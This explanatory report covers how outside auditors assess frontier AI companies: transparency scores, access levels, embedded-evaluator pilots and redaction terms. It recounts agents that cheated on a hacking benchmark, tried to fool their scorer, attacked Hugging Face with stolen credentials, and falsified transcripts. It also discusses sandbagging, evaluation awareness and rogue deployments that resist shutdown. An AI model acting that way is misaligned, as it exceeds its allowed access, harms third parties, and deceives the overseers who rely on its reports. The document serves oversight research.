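The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, models, testing and users. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, partly because the researchers had added companies and changed many of the questions, making the test harder. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

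Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the index's scoring sheet for Google, scores the company on 100 questions, each about a specific fact. For example, Google got no point on the question of which of its products and services supplied the most user data for training. Many of the questions have little to do with safety, so a company could report its safety tests in detail and still score badly.

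*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring guide to compare what 16 companies had made public with eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, so some of those zeros may reflect secrecy rather than neglect.

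Both studies measure how much companies disclose, but a long report can still be based on easy tests or weak elicitation. So the studies are better at identifying companies that disclose very little than at ranking the careful ones.

### Employees as evaluators

The people who carry out a self-assessment depend on the company for their salaries and often own shares in it. They also know things that nobody else does, such as which test the company dropped or which result worried the team. Whether the public learns these things depends partly on what happens to employees who speak up or talk to outsiders.

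In October 2026 OpenAI became the centre of a dispute about this after it dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident it disclosed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI had asked METR, the non-profit evaluator, to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

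When the news broke on October 1, OpenAI said that the three fired safety researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later it called the matter a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company insisted the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but would not be more specific about the reasons. OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

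Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in person but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They write that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation while the work went on, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been talking to other companies about keeping models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to the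 executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but it didn't. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking concerns about the company's Astra model to the press.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right. The company may know of violations that it can't describe without revealing more confidential information or exposing itself to a lawsuit, and the three have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. Either way, if employees don't know which conversations with outside evaluators could get them fired, their safest choice is to talk to evaluators less. Korbak and colleagues say that former colleagues had already become afraid to speak, but give no count or survey.

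The dismissals also removed people with rare knowledge. Korbak had been studying why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. An investigator would need training records to answer that question, as with Google's penalty.

### Do reputation, liability and conviction keep developers honest?

Defenders of self-assessment argue that a developer has strong reasons to be honest even when no one is checking. They say that a scandal would drive away customers, that a company that hid a danger could face ruinous lawsuits, and that many employees joined because they worry about AI and would speak out.

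The best evidence for this view is that developers do publish embarrassing results. Google reported a faulty training run that it could have left out, probably without anyone knowing. Anthropic admitted that its auditing had failed. These disclosures are hard to explain if companies publish only what flatters them, but they don't show how often companies disclose such results, because outsiders can't count the ones that stayed private.

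The evidence on reputation is mixed. Google went from a thin model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, which drew public criticism, to a report of more than 90 pages for Gemini 4 Argon in 2026. But new legal duties to report arrived in the same period and may explain as much of the change. Reputation also matters only for what people can see, and Google confirmed its May hacking incident only after journalists investigated. The five Frontier Model Forum members that Wan and colleagues scored in the transparency index ranked in the middle. The researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one.

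There is much less evidence about liability. A company that could be sued has a reason to test for harm and to warn the people affected. But its lawyers also have a reason to avoid putting worrying results in writing, since a court could later demand the documents. None of the cases above shows which effect is stronger.

Some staff clearly have conviction. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition, Pacing the Frontier, which popularised Wang's term "pacing". Signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is less risky than disclosing a specific result alone, and the dismissal of the three researchers may have widened that difference. In their letter they ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on September 12 to give independent evaluators continuing access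 like an employee's.

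## What can outside auditors check, and with what access?

An outside auditor with access only to the public product can learn little beyond how that product behaves. Deeper access lets the auditor answer more questions, but it also increases the risk of theft, accident and misuse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each kind of access is good for. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the security risks. The second paper was written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on 39 experts, some of them from AI companies.

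### The ladder of access

At the lowest level of access, the auditor uses the same app or programming interface as any customer. The auditor can check the developer's 2% figure by sending the released product the 300 harmful requests from the earlier example. The auditor can't find out what the model could do without its filters, and usage limits may prevent enough attempts for a reliable figure. The test also comes too late to affect the release. This access adds little security risk because customers already have it, though a competitor can still use the model's answers to train a copy, a practice called distillation.

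An auditor with early checkpoints can investigate when a dangerous skill or habit appeared, while the developer still has time to act. Comparing checkpoints also helps auditors avoid crediting safety training with removing a behaviour the model never had. But sharing an unreleased model creates security risks. Hurel and colleagues warn of leaked credentials and of accounts that stay open after a project ends. The results can also go out of date if the developer changes the model before release.

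A model's refusal to explain how to culture a pathogen doesn't show whether it is able to. To find out, the auditor needs a version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse, often called a helpful-only model. Testing this version also shows what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed. Lending it is risky because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a malicious evaluator could use it to help with a cyberattack.

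Reading a model's raw chain of thought can help an auditor tell whether a model with a low score failed the task or chose to fail it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, comes from reading this text. However, raw reasoning could also help a competitor copy the model. It can also mislead auditors. Google found that a penalty it had applied by accident led a model to mention fewer of its shortcuts.

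Auditors can be given different degrees of access to a model's internals. A limited form of access shows the auditor the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who can only send prompts would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, while one who can see the probabilities could read the rate directly. Fine-tuning, or extra training on the auditor's own data, can bring out skills that prompting alone doesn't reveal. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text, and look there for signs of lying or sandbagging that don't appear in the written answer.

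*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. Developers fear that someone will steal the weights or alter them to add a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. They can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting auditors run tests through a restricted interface or on site.

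Training data and logs help explain where a behaviour came from. Auditors can use them to check whether training rewarded cheating, whether a model memorised good answers to a familiar test, and whether the system card left out an awkward result. Sharing them is risky because the data and methods show how to build a similar model, and records of past attacks show which weaknesses the developer knows about.

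Interviews with staff can show whether people follow the written procedures, who could have delayed a release and why the company dropped a test. Without interviews, an auditor may wrongly assume that staff follow the written policy. Interviews depend on employees feeling free to talk, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made them feel less free. Auditors who work for several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

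The risks differ across the five kinds of access that Hurel and colleagues rated. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it.

| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | n/a | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | n/a | Medium | High |
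| Changing internals | Medium | n/a | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | n/a | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | n/a | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. They rate the risk of each kind of access, not the extra risk of giving that access to an auditor. For example, they rate sending queries as "high" risk for bypassing safeguards, but millions of customers can already send queries.

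### From access to confidence

Auditors also need time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

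Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three Access Levels:

- Level 1 allows queries to the model, including checkpoints, versions without refusals and raw reasoning, with basic documentation and at least 20 working days. It might suit a minor update.
- Level 2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and details of the developer's own test methods. It might suit a model with much greater abilities, and the researchers think companies could offer it now.
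- Level 3 adds full access to internals, complete internal reports and transcripts, and more time.

Hurel and colleagues adopted these levels but moved raw reasoning from Level 1 to Level 2, so a developer that advertises "Level 1 access" should say exactly what the auditor received.

An auditor can have good access and still reach a weak conclusion. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), also in January 2026, to describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

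- At AAL-1, the auditor mainly examines a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. Its conclusions are only as good as that information.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company.
- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
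- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived it in any way that matters.

Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of practice at the time. Most outside assessments fell short of that because they used only public information and products. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. AAL-4 is very demanding because auditors would need to know, for instance, that the company had not shown them one model while using another.

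An audit's findings can also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. If a company changed its filters a week after an audit, a finding about the old filters would no longer count.

### Can more queries make up for less access?

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much each extra piece of access improves an audit. They varied the auditor's access to the model's internals, number of queries, and computing power. They simulated the auditor with a small neural network, which they call a probe, and measured computing power by the probe's size.

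The researchers started with models for which they already knew what an audit should find, such as whether a reply was a lie. They gave the probe one combination of resources, trained it on some of the cases and scored it on the rest. They repeated this for many combinations to find which ones led to equally good audits. If a probe with little access and many queries matched one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor could trade one resource for the other.

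One task was to measure unfairness in 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into two groups. The measure was the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|.

Queries and computing power mattered more than access here. More queries help because they reduce sampling error. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, a gap of 15 percentage points, an estimate of that gap from 50 queries per group has a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 50 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 50), or about 10 points. The auditor might easily miss the gap. With 500 queries per group, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

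However, access was decisive when the probe had to catch a dishonest developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to another input. The layers nearest the input helped most, presumably because they still carry details of what the model really received.

The third task used a probe to detect lies by four large language models. Most of the benefit of access came from access to the first hidden layer, while extra queries and computing power helped modestly. For kinds of lies that were not in the probe's training data, more computing power helped, but more access did not always help.

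An auditor who can't see inside a model may therefore be able to negotiate for more queries instead. Extra queries would be a good substitute in a fairness audit, but a poor one if the auditor suspects the developer of faking answers. But the experiment can't show how many extra queries would make up for the lack of inside access in a real safety audit. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers, and none involved drawing out a dangerous skill. The researchers also had labelled lies to train their probes on, which a real auditor may not have. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful that queries can replace inside access, because backdoors can be very hard to find by querying a model, even for an auditor who has all its training data.

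### Is the finished model too late to test?

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage is too late. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but readers can judge the premises apart from that interest.

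Apollo starts from the premise that a model can do serious harm while only the developer is using it, in which case a test just before public release would come after the harm. For example, the model might start running copies of itself inside the company without permission, or corrupt the training of its successor.

Another premise is that the danger depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. The same model may be fairly safe in a company that monitors every agent and stops work when something looks wrong, but dangerous in one that does neither. An auditor who receives only the model can't tell which procedures the company follows.

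Apollo also points to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put its rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. When researchers suppressed this awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased, so a good score may partly reflect the model's awareness of the test. But a model can also recognise a test at an early checkpoint, so evaluation awareness is a better argument for looking inside the model, or at records of its ordinary work, than for testing earlier.

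### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents is a good test of the argument. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how it happened.

OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but mistakes in the benchmark made some agents' tasks impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents found traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages and began leaving messages there. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

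Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers they got by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

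The incident strongly supports the premise about internal use, because the harm occurred during the developer's own tests and one of the models involved was internal. It also supports the premise about procedures, because the faulty tasks and the shared store were part of OpenAI's set-up, and an auditor given only a finished model would not have seen them.

The agents in this case knew they were in a test and behaved worse because of it, which fits less well with the worry that models behave better when they know someone is testing them. Auditors had a different reason to worry, because the agents researched how to alter their own transcripts. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

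The incident also does not show that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the attack. OpenAI already had full access, yet it did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An outsider would have needed to look in the right place at the right time and to have someone to alert.

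### What METR could see at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in late July and August. They had the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, including raw reasoning. They could also ask OpenAI's staff questions, and they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

More access improved the result. The initial plan was a single two-day visit, but the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and later about gaps in it. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a term used throughout the message board, was a stage of the agents' project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to other agents.

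METR answered seven agreed questions about what the agents did, how they worked together and how they reasoned. It concluded that the agents together achieved things none could have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Many also joined the attack despite recognising that it went beyond their assignment.

The investigation did not determine the deeper causes. It did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. As Goyal and colleagues point out, the investigators could not query the main model involved, so they could not test whether it would repeat its behavior under slightly different conditions. They also had far more text than three people could read and relied heavily on AI agents that METR called "often-unreliable". METR's figures for the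 attack are therefore estimates, and its data lacked some relevant activity.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR said nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But readers can't check much of the evidence, because OpenAI allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

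Investigators would need more access to find a root cause. METR's proposals include running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also suggests retraining models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would be the most direct test of a cause, but retraining a large model is expensive and only the developer could readily do it.

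### Auditing four companies

Some months before the attack, METR had tried to assess the conditions that might allow a similar one. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR did not tie the assessment to a product launch, and it plans to repeat the exercise.

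METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence as a detective might:

- Means: what harmful actions were the agents capable of?
- Motive: might they attempt them?
- Opportunity: could they succeed despite the company's safeguards?

Auditors can learn much about a model's means to cause harm, and something about its motive, by testing the model. Its opportunity depends on the company's permissions and monitoring, which a test of the model alone would miss.

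METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against attempts to shut them down. It expected this robustness to grow substantially in the following months. The Hugging Face attack differed somewhat from what METR had described, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself. Still, hundreds of agents coordinated for days on unauthorised work, which makes METR's concern about monitoring look well founded.

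The report's scope is closer to AAL-2 than to an ordinary model test, but the companies supplied much of the information about their own practices. Any of them could also have left the pilot without METR disclosing it, so readers can't know whether a company with worse results dropped out. METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that METR had sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

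### Stating a claim and trying to refute it

An auditor can't examine everything in a company with thousands of employees and millions of agent transcripts. Claim-based auditing narrows the job to a specific safety claim. The developer states the claim with its evidence and assumptions, and the auditor looks for a reason to reject the claim. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are partly claim-based.

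Suppose a developer claims that its monitor covers every agent its staff use. One unmonitored agent would refute the claim. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen runs and finds a monitor on all of them, some other runs may still be unmonitored. If 1% of runs had no monitor, the chance that a sample that size would include none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor could be fairly confident that the monitor covers at least 99% of runs. With a million runs a month, that could still leave nearly 10,000 unmonitored.

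The calculation is also valid only if the auditor sampled from a complete list. If the developer picked the 300 runs, or left one team's agents off the list, the result would be weak evidence about the other runs. The auditor therefore needs access to the underlying records even when the claim is simple.

OpenAI's experiment depended on the assumption that the agents could not communicate, which could have served as a claim for an auditor to test. An auditor trying to refute it would have had good reason to examine anything the agents shared, including the store of software packages. The auditor might still have missed the flaw, but would have known to look for a way the agents could communicate.

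Apollo Research suggests that an independent evaluator could protect a developer's secrets by reviewing sensitive details of a training run and publishing only whether they support the developer's claim. An evaluator that works with several developers can also build expertise in spotting deceptive models. However, the public would have to trust the evaluator's judgement without seeing the evidence.

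A developer that writes its own claims can choose ones that are easy to defend. "We take extensive precautions" is impossible to refute, and a precise claim about pathogens doesn't cover stalking. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to also choose their own measures and judge companies against outside standards. Auditors also have no way to check some claims. In 2025, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful if true, but METR could not verify it.

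### Access without evidence

In September 2026, after several AI companies had promised to let evaluators in, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised a new objection in its title. An auditor with a desk and a login at the company may still learn nothing that would change anyone's mind. The records may be incomplete or too large to search, and the auditor may lack a good test or permission to publish the result. Even then, the company can tell the public that independent experts are on site.

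METR's work at OpenAI supports much of this. Its investigators started with an enormous amount of data but needed two more visits to fill important gaps. Goyal and colleagues' results also support it, since extra access to a model's internals did not always make the probe better at detecting unfamiliar lies.

But auditors can't get some evidence without access. Nobody could have reconstructed the agents' conversations by testing a finished model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that evaluators with employee-like access can also follow up unexpected findings while working under the company's own security controls. It recommends that they first examine how companies monitor their internal agents, what permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned.

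GovAI also proposes continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns, so that evaluators' access produces evidence others can use. The AI Evaluator Forum letter adds that companies should host several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. These measures would make it harder for a company to claim credit merely for having an evaluator present. Companies have only begun to try them. OpenAI signed its first agreements with four assessors in November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised.

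## Who selects, pays and edits the auditor?

When a developer gives an auditor access, it usually chooses the auditor and decides what the auditor may examine and publish. These decisions can change what readers learn even if every sentence in the report is true. A developer might choose a firm known for mild reports, exclude its most worrying model from the audit, or cut a paragraph that contains both a trade secret and bad news.

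### OpenAI's contract terms in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Under these terms, a tester could publish research based on its work if the use was not commercial, the text revealed no confidential information without permission, and OpenAI approved it in writing first. OpenAI said it checked publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause did not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing.

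The contract also defined confidential information broadly, to include unreleased models, their outputs and anything the auditor discovered by using them. A model counted as unreleased if the public could not use that version on the day the auditor wanted to publish. Suppose an auditor got 24 harmful answers to its 300 requests from an early checkpoint and 6 from the finished product. If OpenAI never released that checkpoint, the auditor would need permission to mention the 24. Under another excerpt, most duties of confidentiality ended after two years, though not those covering trade secrets, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model.

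The contract's terms were confidential too, so an auditor couldn't tell readers about the approval clause without permission. Readers who saw no mention of it might have assumed that the auditor needed no approval. OpenAI partly solved this problem by publishing the excerpts.

OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and some declined. No payment depended on the results, but a firm may still hope to be hired to test the next model or to sell the developer something else. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

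Auditors did influence OpenAI's work under these contracts. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, its staff trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. Outside reviewers recommended changes to the method. OpenAI published a list of the changes it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

### Pledges and negotiations in autumn 2026

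At the start of September 2026, Anthropic could still edit what METR wrote for Anthropic's system cards. In a note on its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) explained that it drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. METR did the work under an unpaid agreement. Readers of the system card could not tell whether Anthropic had softened any of the wording.

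That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon also promised "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

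OpenAI gave more detail on September 22 in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix problems before auditors published them, and could request redactions. A delay makes sense if a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. It also lets the developer announce the fix on the same day as the problem, which makes for more favorable news coverage.

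In private, the companies asked for more control than their public statements suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to competitors, and they discussed measures such as having employees watch the evaluators work.

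Two days later Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) reported that METR had sent six evaluators and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

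OpenAI followed on November 16 with four pilots, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's September promise.

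### Choosing the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own auditors. A developer that knows the habits of several competent auditors could hire the most lenient one, which would make its model look safer, just as publishing only the most favorable of several test results does.

OpenAI does not seem to have looked for the most lenient auditors. Mowshowitz, who criticises the pilots on other grounds, calls the assessors credible, and METR and Apollo have both published findings that embarrassed developers. Hiring four organisations also reduces the influence of any one mild report. But the companies can choose different auditors next year, so an auditor that wants to be chosen has a reason to please them.

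Goodfire's pilot is hard to call an audit because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. That refusal shows some independence, but Goodfire's owners would still have reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

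A different concern with Accenture is that a frightening report could hurt its own sales, since its ordinary business includes helping companies and governments adopt AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. A large consulting company would also struggle to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition of having no other significant business with the developer. But Accenture can supply far more people than a small non-profit.

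### Approving staff and setting the scope

OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some screening is reasonable, because an embedded evaluator could steal valuable secrets. But a company could also use a vague security concern to keep out a persistent critic. If auditors published how many people a developer had rejected and the general reason for each rejection, readers could at least notice a pattern.

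The developer also helps decide which questions the auditor will answer. Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the first phase covers no other runs.

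These are sensible subjects after the Hugging Face attack, but they leave a lot out. If METR published a reassuring report about one training run, readers still would not know how models behaved in the others. None of the four pilots is designed to test whether the public product helps someone track a former partner.

### The prospect of being invited back

Auditors can do little without access, which gives a developer influence even over an organisation that takes no money from it, particularly if the developer can decide after each report whether to allow another. GovAI points out that companies may prefer to arrange occasional reviews when they expect good results.

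Transluce's pilot shows how this pressure can arise even when neither side has bad intentions. The six-week pilot begins in early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and better access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably write its first report before the terms of the follow-up are settled. A harsh report might not change those terms, but the people writing it can't be sure.

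One measure that Reuters described could make auditors more dependent on individual developers. To protect secrets, the companies discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An organisation with access to four developers can lose one and still have work at the other three. If it can send its few qualified people to only one developer, they may have nothing to do if that developer cancels the agreement.

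With continuous access, evaluators would not need repeated invitations, but those who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see things as the staff do. GovAI suggests that colleagues who are not embedded should periodically review the findings.

### Comparing the terms of two pilots

Apollo and Transluce have described their agreements with OpenAI in some detail. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes set out Apollo's terms.

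| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks |
| Payment | OpenAI provides tools and computing power | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
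| Redaction right | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the auditor may not publish | Information from talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Results about internal-only models |
| Right to say what OpenAI refused | Yes, including refusals to confirm what employees said | Yes, including requests for access, and how refusals affected the conclusions |

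Apollo's rule about what employees tell it is the more unusual restriction. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitoring records. If it can't see those records, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the claim is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

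This rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken or know only some of the facts, and an attestation makes the company answerable for the statement. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over information that exists only in employees' memories, which is often what an auditor sought inside access to learn.

Transluce may examine at least one internal-only model, but the public will hear only about released ones. That is a large gap, since an internal model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. The committee has authority over the company, but outsiders will have to trust it to act on any problem found in an internal model.

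### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR's work at Anthropic is the clearest example so far of how a developer's right to redact can affect an auditor's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

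Readers know that Anthropic used its right to redact because METR's agreement let METR disclose it. The agreement also let METR say whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

To see why such a right matters, suppose an auditor finds ten important pieces of evidence, six reassuring and four worrying, and the developer removes the four because they reveal how it trains its models. Readers then see only reassuring evidence. If the auditor can say that the developer removed four pieces, readers know that anywhere from six to all ten of the pieces were reassuring. If the auditor can also say that the missing evidence weakened its conclusion, readers know not to treat the published six as the whole case.

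The auditor's right to disclose redactions also discourages unnecessary ones. A developer may decide that a paragraph doesn't need to be secret if removing it means the report will carry a notice that the auditor could not publish its best evidence. That pressure will fade if every report carries the same notice and readers start to ignore it.

METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same redaction terms, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company with full control of the text would have had good reason to remove that second conclusion. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers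 worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment of Anthropic's research also raised concern in the field about how close companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself.

Still, readers have to take the verdict on trust. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Other experts might interpret the evidence differently, but those outside the two organisations cannot examine it.

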